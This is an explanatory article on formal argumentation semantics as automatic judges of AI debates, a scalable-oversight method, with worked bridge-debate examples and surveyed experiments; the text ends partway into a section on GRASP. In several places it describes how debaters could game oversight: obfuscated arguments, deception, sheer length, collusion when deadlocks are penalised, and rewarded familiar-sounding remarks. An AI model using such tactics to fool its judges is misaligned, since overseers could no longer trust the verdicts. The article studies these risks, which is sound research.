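# Formal argumentation semantics as judges of debates between AI systems

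## AI debates, argument graphs and the rules that compute a verdict

In an AI debate, two AI systems, or a human and an AI system, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which side won. The judge is normally a person or a language model (the kind of AI program behind chatbots). The judging is holistic, meaning that the judge reads the whole exchange and gives one verdict, and no rule sets how much each argument counts.

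Formal argumentation, a field between logic and computer science, offers another way to decide a debate. A person or a program first turns the transcript into an argument graph. Each argument becomes a node, and an arrow from one node to another marks an attack, meaning the first argument gives reason to reject the second. Some versions add arrows for support, where the first argument gives reason to accept the second. A fixed mathematical rule, called a semantics, then computes from the graph which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is. The same graph always yields the same result, and anyone can check the calculation by hand if the graph is small. How far to trust the result depends on the rule and on how accurately the graph represents what the debaters said.

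### The debate game

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A system that knows more than its raters may earn the same reward for an answer that only looks right. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between AI systems as a remedy, with a second, equally able system looking for flaws in the first one's answer.

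In an AI debate, two debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the winner under a simple instruction, such as to favour whoever made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, because they search for the arguments and the judge only has to weigh them.

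The case for AI debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who says something false gives the opponent an easy point, so the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides at each step, and the debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind again. Alice and Bob follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments, without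 listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the season. If both play well, the way that line ends is evidence about the whole tree.

A theoretical result supports the hope. Complexity theory sorts questions by how much computation they need, and Irving and colleagues asked which questions debate could settle if both sides played perfectly and a fast algorithm were the judge. Alone, such an algorithm can answer the questions in the class P. If it can check an answer proposed by one powerful system, it can settle the questions in NP. With two opposed systems and enough turns, it can settle those in PSPACE, which are all the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs.

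One of their examples is counting the primes below a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, one of the two half-counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and about twenty rounds reduce a range of a million numbers to one. The judge does some addition and tests a single number for primality. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE. In their modest experiment, two agents argued over the identity of a handwritten digit before an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

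*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train real systems. Its assumptions include that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough, and that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

### How well human and model judges do

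Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In an early test with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly competitive student debaters to argue about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. According to Buhl and colleagues' summary of the experiments, by 2025 debate had helped where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the benefit had not carried over to cases where everyone saw much the same material.

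Results from 2026 are more detailed but still mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no gain. Debate did help judges correct their beliefs, but their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

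Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges without giving them any prior belief. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models started with high scores, so debate had less room to improve them than it had with people, but that doesn't explain the declines.

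In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles with checkable answers. One strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judges' macro-F1 score, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. It made no difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are few, and Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis.

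They also removed the rebuttals and saw no measurable change. One independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit. This may weaken the case for argument graphs, since much of their purpose is to track replies to replies. The later replies may have added little in these tasks, or the judges may have made little use of them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

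Some evidence suggests that how well debate works depends on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers resolve their disagreement step by step to reach a shared answer. The weakest model judge did better with the cooperative format, by 6.3% on average, while stronger judges did better with debate, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper's proposed explanation is that a weak judge can follow a stepwise resolution more easily than it can arbitrate between two sophisticated opponents. Model judges also disagree with one another. Human verdicts can shift with features of presentation unrelated to correctness, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

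### Arguments as a graph

Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but if two strong programs play the game out, the novice can count the score. The comparison suggests using rules as the judge, since the rules of Go determine who won. Arguments in ordinary language have no scoring rules, and a formal semantics is an attempt to supply them.

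Most of the vocabulary comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung wanted to give a precise account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." He ignored the content of arguments and defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments plus a list of which attacks which. Everything else follows from that list.

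Suppose two debaters argue about whether a town should close a bridge, and the exchange yields three arguments:

- a: The town should close the bridge, because the inspection found cracks.
- b: The cracks are only in the paint.
- c: Ultrasound shows that the cracks reach the steel.

Here b attacks a, c attacks b, and nothing attacks c. Most readers will want to accept a and c and reject b, and Dung's definitions give that result without using any facts about bridges.

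A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member, so {a, c} is conflict-free but {a, b} isn't. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by at least one member of the set. The set {c} defends a, because b is the only attacker of a and c attacks b. Every set, including the empty set, defends an argument that has no attackers.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compute the grounded extension with a function that takes a set of arguments and returns all the arguments that set defends. They apply the function first to the empty set and then to each output until the output stops changing. On the bridge graph, the first pass returns {c}. The second returns {a, c}, since c defends a. The third returns {a, c} again, so the computation stops. Argument b never enters because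 c attacks it and no argument attacks c. The grounded extension is {a, c}, so the side that wants the bridge closed wins.

Now the other debater adds a fourth argument.

- d: The ultrasound device was uncalibrated.

Argument d clearly attacks c. One can also read c as an attack on d, because someone who offers an ultrasound reading as evidence implies that the device worked. If we draw arrows in both directions, every argument has an attacker, since b attacks a, c attacks b, and c and d attack each other. The empty set then defends no argument, so the first pass adds nothing, the grounded extension is empty, and neither side has established anything under this rule.

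Dung's preferred extensions give a more permissive reading of the same graph. A set of arguments is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger one. The bridge graph with mutual attack has two preferred extensions. One is {a, c}, where c attacks both b and d. The other is {b, d}, where d protects b by attacking c. Both are coherent positions, and the semantics gives no reason to choose between them.

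Dung illustrates the same pattern with a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and each side has its own preferred extension. Dung calls the grounded reading sceptical and the preferred reading credulous. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension. A judge who applies the grounded rule accepts only arguments that belong to every preferred extension.

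The verdict depends on the second arrow between c and d, which runs from c to d. If the person who builds the graph decides that d attacks c but c does not attack d, then d has no attacker. The first pass returns {d}, the second adds b, and the grounded extension is {b, d}, so the bridge stays open. One judgment about how to read a sentence has turned a stalemate into a win, and no semantics can make that judgment, because it works only from the arrows in the graph.

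These sets can also be described in terms of a game, which is closer to an actual debate. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) describes a game in which a proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks the attacker, and the two continue in turn. An argument belongs to the grounded extension when the proponent can answer every move the opponent makes and every line of play ends. In the three-argument bridge debate, play runs a, b, c and stops because the opponent has no move left. If c and a fourth argument, d, attack each other, play runs a, b, c, d, c, d and never stops, so the proponent cannot win in the grounded sense. The proponent can still win by the looser standard that matches preferred extensions, which requires an answer to every opposing move and does not allow both sides to use the same argument.

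### Strength as a number

An extension either includes an argument or excludes it, but a debate often leaves a claim weakened and still fairly plausible. Gradual semantics instead give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. The rule starts from the argument's base score, which is its strength before the rule counts any attack or support, and computes its final strength. A person may set the base scores, a language model may estimate them, or they may all start at 0.5.

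One gradual semantics is enough to show how the family works. In 2016 Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced a method known as DF-QuAD. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into a single attacking force A. If their final strengths are x₁, x₂ and so on, then

A = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…

The supporters combine in the same way into a supporting force S, and either force is 0 when there is nothing to combine. Two attackers of strength 0.5 give a force of 0.75, and any attacker of strength 1 brings the force to 1 whatever the others are. The rule then compares the two forces:

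if A is at least S: final strength = base − base × (A − S)

if S is greater than A: final strength = base + (1 − base) × (S − A)

For example, argument b, that the cracks are only in the paint, might have a base score of 0.5, and c, the ultrasound result, might attack it with a strength of 0.8. If no argument supports b, its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. If an argument of strength 0.6 supports b, perhaps a record of the same paint cracking on other bridges, it offsets most of the attack, and b's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4. When attack and support are equally strong, an argument keeps its base score.

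In a graph without loops, the calculation starts at the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the main claim. A decision rule then turns the claim's final score into a verdict. Han and colleagues, for example, count a claim as true if that score is 0.5 or above. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) points out that DF-QuAD is deterministic given the graph and the base scores.

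When two arguments attack each other, each one's strength depends on the other's, so neither can be computed first. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni treat the strengths as unknowns in a system of equations, for the case where every base score is 0.5. They argue that a solution always exists and conjecture that it is unique. In the bridge graph, if each letter stands for its argument's strength, c = 0.5 × (1 − d) and d = 0.5 × (1 − c), so both are one third. The strengths of b and a are then one third too.

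The table applies the three rules to the bridge debate, with every base score at 0.5.

| Attacks in the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | DF-QuAD strength of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| b on a, c on b | {a, c} | {a, c} | 0.375 |
| b on a, c on b, c and d on each other | empty | {a, c} and {b, d} | 0.333 |
| b on a, c on b, d on c | {b, d} | {b, d} | 0.3125 |

The claim that the bridge should close is, as it should be, strongest when the ultrasound result goes unchallenged and weakest when the calibration objection has no answer. Yet with a threshold of 0.5 the claim loses in all three rows, including the first, where the grounded extension accepts it. In that row c cuts b from 0.5 to 0.25, but b's remaining strength still pulls a below its starting point. A reply can weaken an attacker but removes it altogether only if the reply has strength 1, whereas under the grounded rule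 any accepted reply is enough.

Supports can change this. A finding that cracks reach the steel is both a direct reason to close the bridge and a reply to the remark about paint, so one could fairly draw a support arrow from c to a. In the graph without d, the claim then has an attacking force of 0.25 and a supporting force of 0.5. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so it now wins even though the three sentences are the same.

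## Proposals to let a formal rule judge a debate

The bridge graph already had its arrows and base scores. A judge that starts from a raw transcript needs both, as well as a way to pick a winner from the computed result. Han and colleagues derived a four-step workflow from existing methods that combine language models with formal argumentation: build the graph, assign scores or preferences, apply the semantics (the only step that is pure calculation), and make the decision.

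### From transcript to verdict in four steps

To build the graph, a person or a model decides which passages count as arguments, where each argument begins and ends, and which arguments attack or support others. In the bridge debate, someone had to decide at this step whether c attacks d. Some methods, such as ArgLLM and Qnt-Arg, also add arguments that nobody made in the debate by having a language model write them for a rule to evaluate.

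The second step depends on the semantics. A gradual semantics needs base scores, while one that accepts or rejects arguments can do without them but may use preferences to settle conflicts. In Qlt-Arg, one of Han and colleagues' own methods, a model gives each piece of evidence a credibility score. When two pieces contradict each other, the program adds an attack from the more credible piece to the less credible one, or no attack if their scores are equal. Other methods start every argument at a fixed value such as 0.5, or follow a list of priorities. A fixed value gives a rumour and a laboratory result the same starting strength, which is itself a judgement about the evidence.

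The third step is the calculation. Someone still has to choose the semantics beforehand, and that choice can decide the outcome, as it did in the bridge debate.

The fourth step turns strengths or accepted arguments into a verdict. This can be done by applying a threshold to the main claim or comparing the two sides' scores, though someone has to choose the threshold and decide how to handle ties. In some methods, the formal rule's output is only an input to a language model, which makes the final decision. In Qlt-Arg, for example, the final model receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the items in the grounded extension, then gives its own answer.

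### ArgRank

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues set out to replace the human judge entirely with an automatic score for how well each party to a debate had argued. They work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

They found Dung's graphs too coarse for this, because attacks and acceptance are all-or-nothing, so a slightly better argument often gets no higher score. That matters if the score is used to train a debater, because training works by rewarding small improvements.

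Their algorithm, ArgRank, makes every utterance a node and draws an arc from each node to every other. The weight of an arc comes from a natural language inference model, which is a language model trained on human-labelled pairs of statements to tell whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If p is the model's raw score for "implies" and q its raw score for "contradicts", then

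weight = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(q))

The weight is close to 1 for strong support, close to 0 for a strong attack, and 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

ArgRank then runs PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Every node starts with some authority and passes it along its arcs, more along the heavier ones, and this repeats until the values settle. A node gets high authority if other nodes with high authority support it. Finally, ArgRank averages the authority of each party's utterances and rescales the averages so that they add up to 1. In a long debate, it can count only the last few utterances from each party.

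In this example from the bridge debate, attacks have weight 0 and all other arcs have weight 0.5. The example leaves out the small constant that PageRank normally gives every node. Argument b attacks a, so b passes all its authority to c. Argument c attacks b, so c passes all its authority to a. Argument a attacks nothing, so it divides its authority equally between b and c. The values settle at 0.4 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.4 for c, and the side that wants the bridge closed leads by 0.67 to 0.33.

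If the other side adds d, and d attacks c but c does not attack d, the side that wants the bridge closed trails by 0.46 to 0.54. If c and d attack each other, that side leads by 0.56 to 0.44, whereas the grounded rule gives a stalemate. ArgRank almost always puts one side ahead. It also has no special node for the main claim, so it measures how well each party argued overall. Because no arc can have a negative weight, an attack in ArgRank only withholds support.

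### Training a debater on the score

Bricman and colleagues used ArgRank as the reward for DebateGPT, a language model they trained by having it debate itself. Before each debate, the training program randomly sets the number of parties, rounds and facts, and each party's goal. The facts are statements that belong to no party and are meant to keep the debate connected to the outside world. They enter the graph with everything else, so a party does better when the facts support it.

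A party's reward depends mainly on its own ArgRank score, but other parties' scores can raise or lower it. Suppose two parties score 0.8 and 0.2, and the first has a weight of 1.1 on its own score and −0.3 on its rival's. Its reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. The program draws these weights at random, around 1 for a party's own score and around 0 for any other party's, so that some parties in debates of three or more have reason to form alliances.

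DebateGPT is given the specification and generates each party's turns. ArgRank scores the parties, and the program sets the reward to zero where the text fails a few simple checks on form. The program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, discards the debates and generates new ones with the updated model. Because the model plays every party, each improvement also gives it stronger opponents in the next round.

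Bricman and colleagues expect this training to produce something like a lawyer, which argues for whichever party it represents, whatever the merits. They hope to get at the truth by giving every position an equally skilled advocate and comparing the cases. Their proposal differs from that of Irving and colleagues in having no human judge and in tolerating deceptive debaters. They tolerate deception because they are interested in how easily a position can withstand attack, and they expect some positions to be easier to defend than others even by deceptive means.

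They also see a limit to the method. The inference model learned from human text and doesn't change during training, so the arc weights can't reflect anything that no human has ever known. They consider two remedies but built neither. The first is to hold a smaller debate about each pair of statements to decide whether one supports the other. But the smaller debate needs arc weights too, so the process would never end unless one stopped it at some fixed depth. The second is to use a language model's internal activity to measure whether two statements fit together.

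### How ArgRank and DebateGPT performed

Bricman and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately, and most of the results were poor. To test the inference models, they wrote a hundred examples of a valid pattern and a hundred of a fallacy that resembles it. In one valid example, the premises are that a dog barks whenever it notices an intruder and that the dog is silent, and the conclusion is that it has noticed nobody. In the matching fallacy, the second premise is that the dog has noticed nobody, and the conclusion is that it is silent. A good model should give the valid inferences higher scores.

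They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid example scores higher than a randomly chosen fallacy. Guessing would produce a value of 0.5. Performance fell as model size increased, from about 0.7 for the smallest model (22 million parameters) to about 0.48 for the largest (304 million).

Even the 0.7 was misleading. The team moved the negations around, which kept the logical form but produced odd statements, such as that a dog barks only when there is no intruder. Models of every size did little better than chance on these, and seemed to respond to how plausible the content sounded. Few real debates depend on this kind of deduction, so the test alone doesn't show that the arc weights are useless. The result is more worrying for training, where a debater could earn a reward for familiar-sounding remarks that don't support its case.

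The second test compared ArgRank's verdicts with human ones. The team used ChatGPT to help write 35 two-party debates of about five rounds each. The human verdict on each debate was the majority view of three team members who hadn't helped write the debates. ArgRank's verdict matched the human one in 54% of the debates, which is close to chance for two parties.

A more traditional method agreed in 80% of the debates. Team members rewrote each debate by hand in ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and inference rules, and then applied grounded semantics. They also supplied preferences to break ties. For example, one argument might be that London will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and another that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. The two attack each other, and the first wins only if the team members judge the BBC more trustworthy.

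The 80% therefore depends on the people who encoded the debates as well as on the rule. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences often came from outside the debate and depended on the encoder's beliefs about the world. Someone who has just read a debate may already have a winner in mind when ranking its arguments. The result suggests that a formal semantics can reproduce human verdicts when people do the first two steps, but it gives little evidence about whether a program could do them.

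In the third test, the trained DebateGPT won 38 of 64 debates (59%) against its untrained version. If the two were equally good, the trained version would still win at least 38 about one time in twelve. If ArgRank chose the winners, as it did in training, the result would also be weak evidence about whether people would find the trained model's arguments better.

Bricman and colleagues also ran debates among four sizes of GPT-2, an older family of language models, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. From largest to smallest, the models scored 1242, 922, 1066 and 770. Each pair debated only 16 times, so the second largest may have ranked below the third largest by chance. The researchers call their whole treatment exploratory.

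### From raw text to a graph that people can query

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) had a different purpose in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, which was to help people analyse debates, especially political ones. They object that when someone asks a language model for the most acceptable left-wing arguments on climate, the answer may change between attempts and comes with no explicit line of reasoning.

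Their system starts from the text of a debate. A specially trained language model marks the arguments, and another model extracts the speakers, parties, topics and relations between arguments. In their example, the Greens claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions. The conservatives attack this claim, saying the tax raises costs for households and firms, and the Greens support it by adding that the revenue can pay for renewable energy. The base scores are 0.7 for the claim, 0.6 for the attack and 0.8 for the support.

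To compute final strengths, Alfano and colleagues use a gradual semantics called Quadratic Energy. It adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers, and converts the difference D into an energy E:

E = D² / (1 + D²)

If D is positive: final strength = base + (1 − base) × E

If D is zero or negative: final strength = base − base × E

In the carbon-tax example, D is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so E is about 0.038 and the claim rises from 0.7 to 0.712. DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.76 from the same scores, because it doesn't square the difference. The system can also give each attack and support its own strength. If both relations have strength 0.5, D falls to 0.1 and the claim ends at 0.703.

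The system sets base scores in a less familiar way. A language model rates the strength of each argument, and the system then adjusts the rating according to how predictable the argument's wording is, given the preceding text. The rating rises if the argument is more predictable than the average in that debate and falls if it is less predictable. In a longer version of the carbon-tax debate, this cut the statement "we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality for the people of Birmingham and beyond" from 0.9 to 0.40, and raised the remark about spending the revenue on renewable energy from 0.8 to 1. Alfano and colleagues interpret predictability as plausibility in context, but stock phrases are also predictable, and a good argument can be surprising.

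For each pair of arguments, the model gives probabilities that the later one attacks the earlier one, supports it or is unrelated to it. The system draws an attack or support link if that relation's probability exceeds the other two combined by more than a set threshold. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it would draw an attack of strength 0.6. An argument can attack or support only earlier ones, so the graph has no loops. In the bridge debate, d could attack c but c could not attack d, which favours whoever spoke last.

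There is little evidence that the method works. Alfano and colleagues wrote ten debates of about 320 words each, processed them with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and compared their scores with those the model gave when simply asked. The new base scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.25 against 0.11, but that doesn't show they were more accurate, and the researchers didn't compare the scores with human ratings. The results for relations are more persuasive. Speakers rarely attack their own arguments, and only 7.17% of the attacks that the new method found were between arguments by the same speaker, compared with 17.75% when the model was simply asked.

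Users can then query the graph. In the carbon-tax example, a query for arguments stronger than 0.75 returns only the one about renewable energy, which has a strength of 0.8. A query for left-wing arguments on climate that right-wing parties attacked returns the claim about emissions, at 0.703. The system doesn't name a winner, so anyone using it as a judge would have to add the fourth step.

### Dialogues between people and AI systems

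In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (2017), Modgil proposed using formal argumentation during a discussion. The participants' assertions go into a shared record, and the arguments that can be built from it make up the graph. A claim stands if an accepted argument supports it. Each move counts as winning or losing according to the replies to it, so the system can tell participants at any point who is ahead and which move needs a reply.

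Modgil wants such dialogues partly for reasons from psychology. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and checking what they say. People who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already believe, but in a group they can catch one another's mistakes, provided they share an interest in getting the answer right.

The other reason is AI alignment. Some researchers want AI systems to learn human values by watching what people do and asking them questions. Modgil objects that people don't always behave ethically and are often unsure what is right, especially when a new technology raises unprecedented questions. He proposes that people and AI systems debate such questions together, with the AI contributing information and foresight and the people contributing their values. He calls this value deliberation.

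Debaters could also argue about which arguments to prefer. If arguments A and B conflict, a third argument can attack B's attack on A by giving a reason to prefer A. Someone may then argue for the opposite preference. Modgil's paper is a position paper with no experiment. It lists problems that formal models had yet to solve, including arguments with unstated parts and reasoners with limited time and memory.

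Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) extended the proposal to large language models in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*. They argue that research has focused too much on persuasion dialogues, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that joint reasoning needs inquiry dialogues. In an inquiry, several participants can build one argument together, and a participant may attack their own argument.

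One of their examples is a travel assistant that offers a user a week in Dubai or a week in Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, answers that Dubai has unethical labour practices, according to Amnesty International. The two holiday options attack each other in the graph, and the user's reason defeats the case for Dubai, which leaves Miami undefeated. The assistant also learns an ethical preference that it can use next time.

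In a harder example, a user says that abortion should be illegal because all humans have a right to life, and the program raises a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, which makes their claim acceptable again. The program then asks why it takes precedence, and the claim fails unless the user can defend the preference. The program might also ask about the death penalty and point out a contradiction if the user supports it. It is meant to show the user the range of ethical reasoning on the question, not to persuade them.

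Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want inquiry dialogues to establish exactly the claims that follow from what the participants believe. To get this result, they assume that the participants are honest and make every relevant move the rules allow. These assumptions are reasonable among people who want the same answer, but much less safe with an AI system whose honesty is in doubt. Adversarial debate is meant to work without them by giving an opponent a reason to expose falsehoods. Inquiry may therefore suit decisions about values made with a system that people already trust, while debate may suit checking a system that they don't.

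### The case for a formal judge

ArgRank and the two proposals for dialogue come from work on AI alignment. Alfano and colleagues designed their system to analyze human debates, and many of the methods that Han and colleagues compare check facts or predict who won a human debate. Only ArgRank judges debates between AI systems, but a judge of this kind could use parts of the others. The argument for building such a judge rests on four premises. If all four hold, developers have good reason to let a formal rule decide AI debates instead of a person or model that reads the whole transcript.

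1. **The graph keeps what matters in the debate.** Everything that ought to affect the verdict appears as an argument, an attack, a support, a score or a preference. What the graph leaves out, such as tone and fluency, is what a good judge would ignore anyway.

2. **The semantics captures the right notion of winning.** The side that comes out ahead under the rule is the side that deserves to win. For Bricman and colleagues this is the side with the strongest arguments, and an argument is strong to the extent that other strong arguments support it. If the debate is meant to supervise an AI system, winning must also be a good sign that the answer is true.

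3. **The verdict is harder to game than a judge is.** A debater can win over a human or model judge with confident phrasing or sheer length. A fixed rule responds only to the graph, so a debater who trains against it can improve its chances only by making better arguments.

4. **People can inspect and challenge the verdict.** Anyone can trace the result back to particular arguments, arrows and scores. Someone who disagrees can dispute one of them, change it and run the calculation again.

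## What it means for an argument to win

When a judge rules that the town should close the bridge, the verdict could mean that the claim is acceptable given the arguments the debaters made, that the case for it persuaded people, that the case would survive every possible objection, or that the claim is true. Until we distinguish these meanings, it is hard to assess whether a semantics captures the right notion of winning.

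### Accepted, persuasive, robust and true

In *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, Prakken (2024) starts from Aristotle's division between logic, dialectic and rhetoric and distinguishes kinds of argument strength that match most of these meanings. Logical strength has two parts. Inferential strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion when that argument is considered alone, and contextual strength is how well the conclusion holds up within a given set of arguments. Rhetorical strength is the power to persuade an audience, which is a matter for psychology. Dialectical strength is how hard an argument is to challenge as a discussion goes on.

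Dung's semantics compute contextual strength, which is how well an argument holds up against counterarguments within a fixed body of information. A discussion can bring in more information, so Prakken models dialectical strength with expansions of a graph, which add new arguments and attacks. An argument is dialectically stronger if there are fewer ways to attack it successfully in such expansions. Prakken notes that many decision-makers already understand this and give as few reasons as they can, so that there is less to appeal against.

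Suppose that in the bridge debate with three arguments, the ultrasound device was uncalibrated, the cracks are only in the paint, and the bridge is safe, but nobody mentions the calibration. The grounded extension is {a, c}, so the rule accepts the false claim that the town should close the bridge, even though the calculation contains no mistake. The claim wins against the arguments in the graph, but it isn't robust, because an unanswered attack from d on c would change the extension to {b, d}. Whether the claim persuades anyone is a separate question, since residents who dread the detour may side with b regardless of the graph.

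Robustness doesn't guarantee truth either. If the calibration records are missing and nobody can discover the fault, the false claim may survive every objection anyone can raise. A true claim can also be defeated by a mistaken objection that nobody has the evidence to answer. A developer who uses debate to supervise an AI system wants the truth, and acceptance is only evidence of it. How good that evidence is depends on whether the opponent was able and motivated to find the right objection.

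Evaluations can easily confuse these notions. Prakken's example is a test of Debater, a program that argues with people, in which twenty annotators rated whether the first speaker had performed decently. It is unclear whether they were rating logic or persuasiveness, or even whether they were all rating the same thing.

### Accepted in every extension, or in one

With a fixed graph, a judge must also choose how many of the preferred extensions a winning claim has to belong to. Credulous acceptance requires at least one, and sceptical acceptance requires all. (Dung used the same two words to contrast preferred and grounded semantics.) When c and d attack each other, the preferred extensions are {a, c} and {b, d}. Both a and b then win under credulous acceptance, even though b attacks a, and neither wins under sceptical acceptance.

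Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can still accept arguments that the grounded rule does not. Suppose that an ultrasound test and an X-ray both show cracks in the steel, but the ultrasound places them only at the north end and the X-ray only at the south end. Each result attacks b, and each attacks the other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one containing a and the ultrasound result, the other a and the X-ray result. Since a belongs to both, it wins under sceptical acceptance.

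When an argument recovers because its attacker is attacked, researchers call this "reinstatement". They call this version, where the two defenders contradict each other, "floating reinstatement". One can argue that b is wrong whichever test is right, so a should win. But the conflict is also a sign that something went wrong with the testing, and perhaps both results are wrong. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, quote the logician John Horty, who found that most people he showed such a case were suspicious of the conclusion.

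An empty grounded extension leaves it unclear whether the arguments lost or the debate is undecided. Three labels distinguish these cases. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. If c and d attack each other, the grounded rule leaves all four bridge arguments undecided. If only d attacks c, then b is in and a is out. A judge who checks only whether a is in the grounded extension will miss this difference, because a is absent in both cases.

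Published definitions differ on how to treat undecided arguments. Rahwan and colleagues count every argument outside the grounded extension as rejected. Prakken counts such an argument as credulously justified if no member of the grounded extension attacks it. In the deadlocked bridge debate, the programmer's choice between these definitions determines whether all four arguments are rejected or all four are credulously justified.

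Numerical thresholds can also hide a deadlock. Under DF-QuAD with a threshold of 0.5, the claim that the bridge should close loses both when c and d are deadlocked and when the calibration objection has no answer.

A judge who notices the deadlock could ask for another round, pass the debate to a person, or apply a default rule about which side must prove its case. If the dispute is about values, the audience's priorities might settle it. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) break ties at random in their model of debate and mention letting the judge ignore uninformative debates.

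When verdicts are also training rewards, this choice affects how the debaters argue. If a deadlock is penalised less than a defeat, a losing debater has reason to look for any argument that trades attacks with the opponent's best one. Penalising both sides for a deadlock would remove that incentive, but the game would no longer be zero-sum, and Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters might then gain by colluding. When there is time, another round seems the best response to a deadlock, because the graph shows which point needs more evidence (in the bridge debate, the calibration of the device).

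### When any reply counts as a defence

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard, structural sufficiency. An argument meets it if each of its attackers is itself attacked by some argument in the graph, so an argument with no attackers passes automatically. The paper contrasts this with global sufficiency, which may also require an argument to withstand foreseeable objections that nobody has made. Structural sufficiency doesn't depend on such objections, or on truth, style or persuasiveness.

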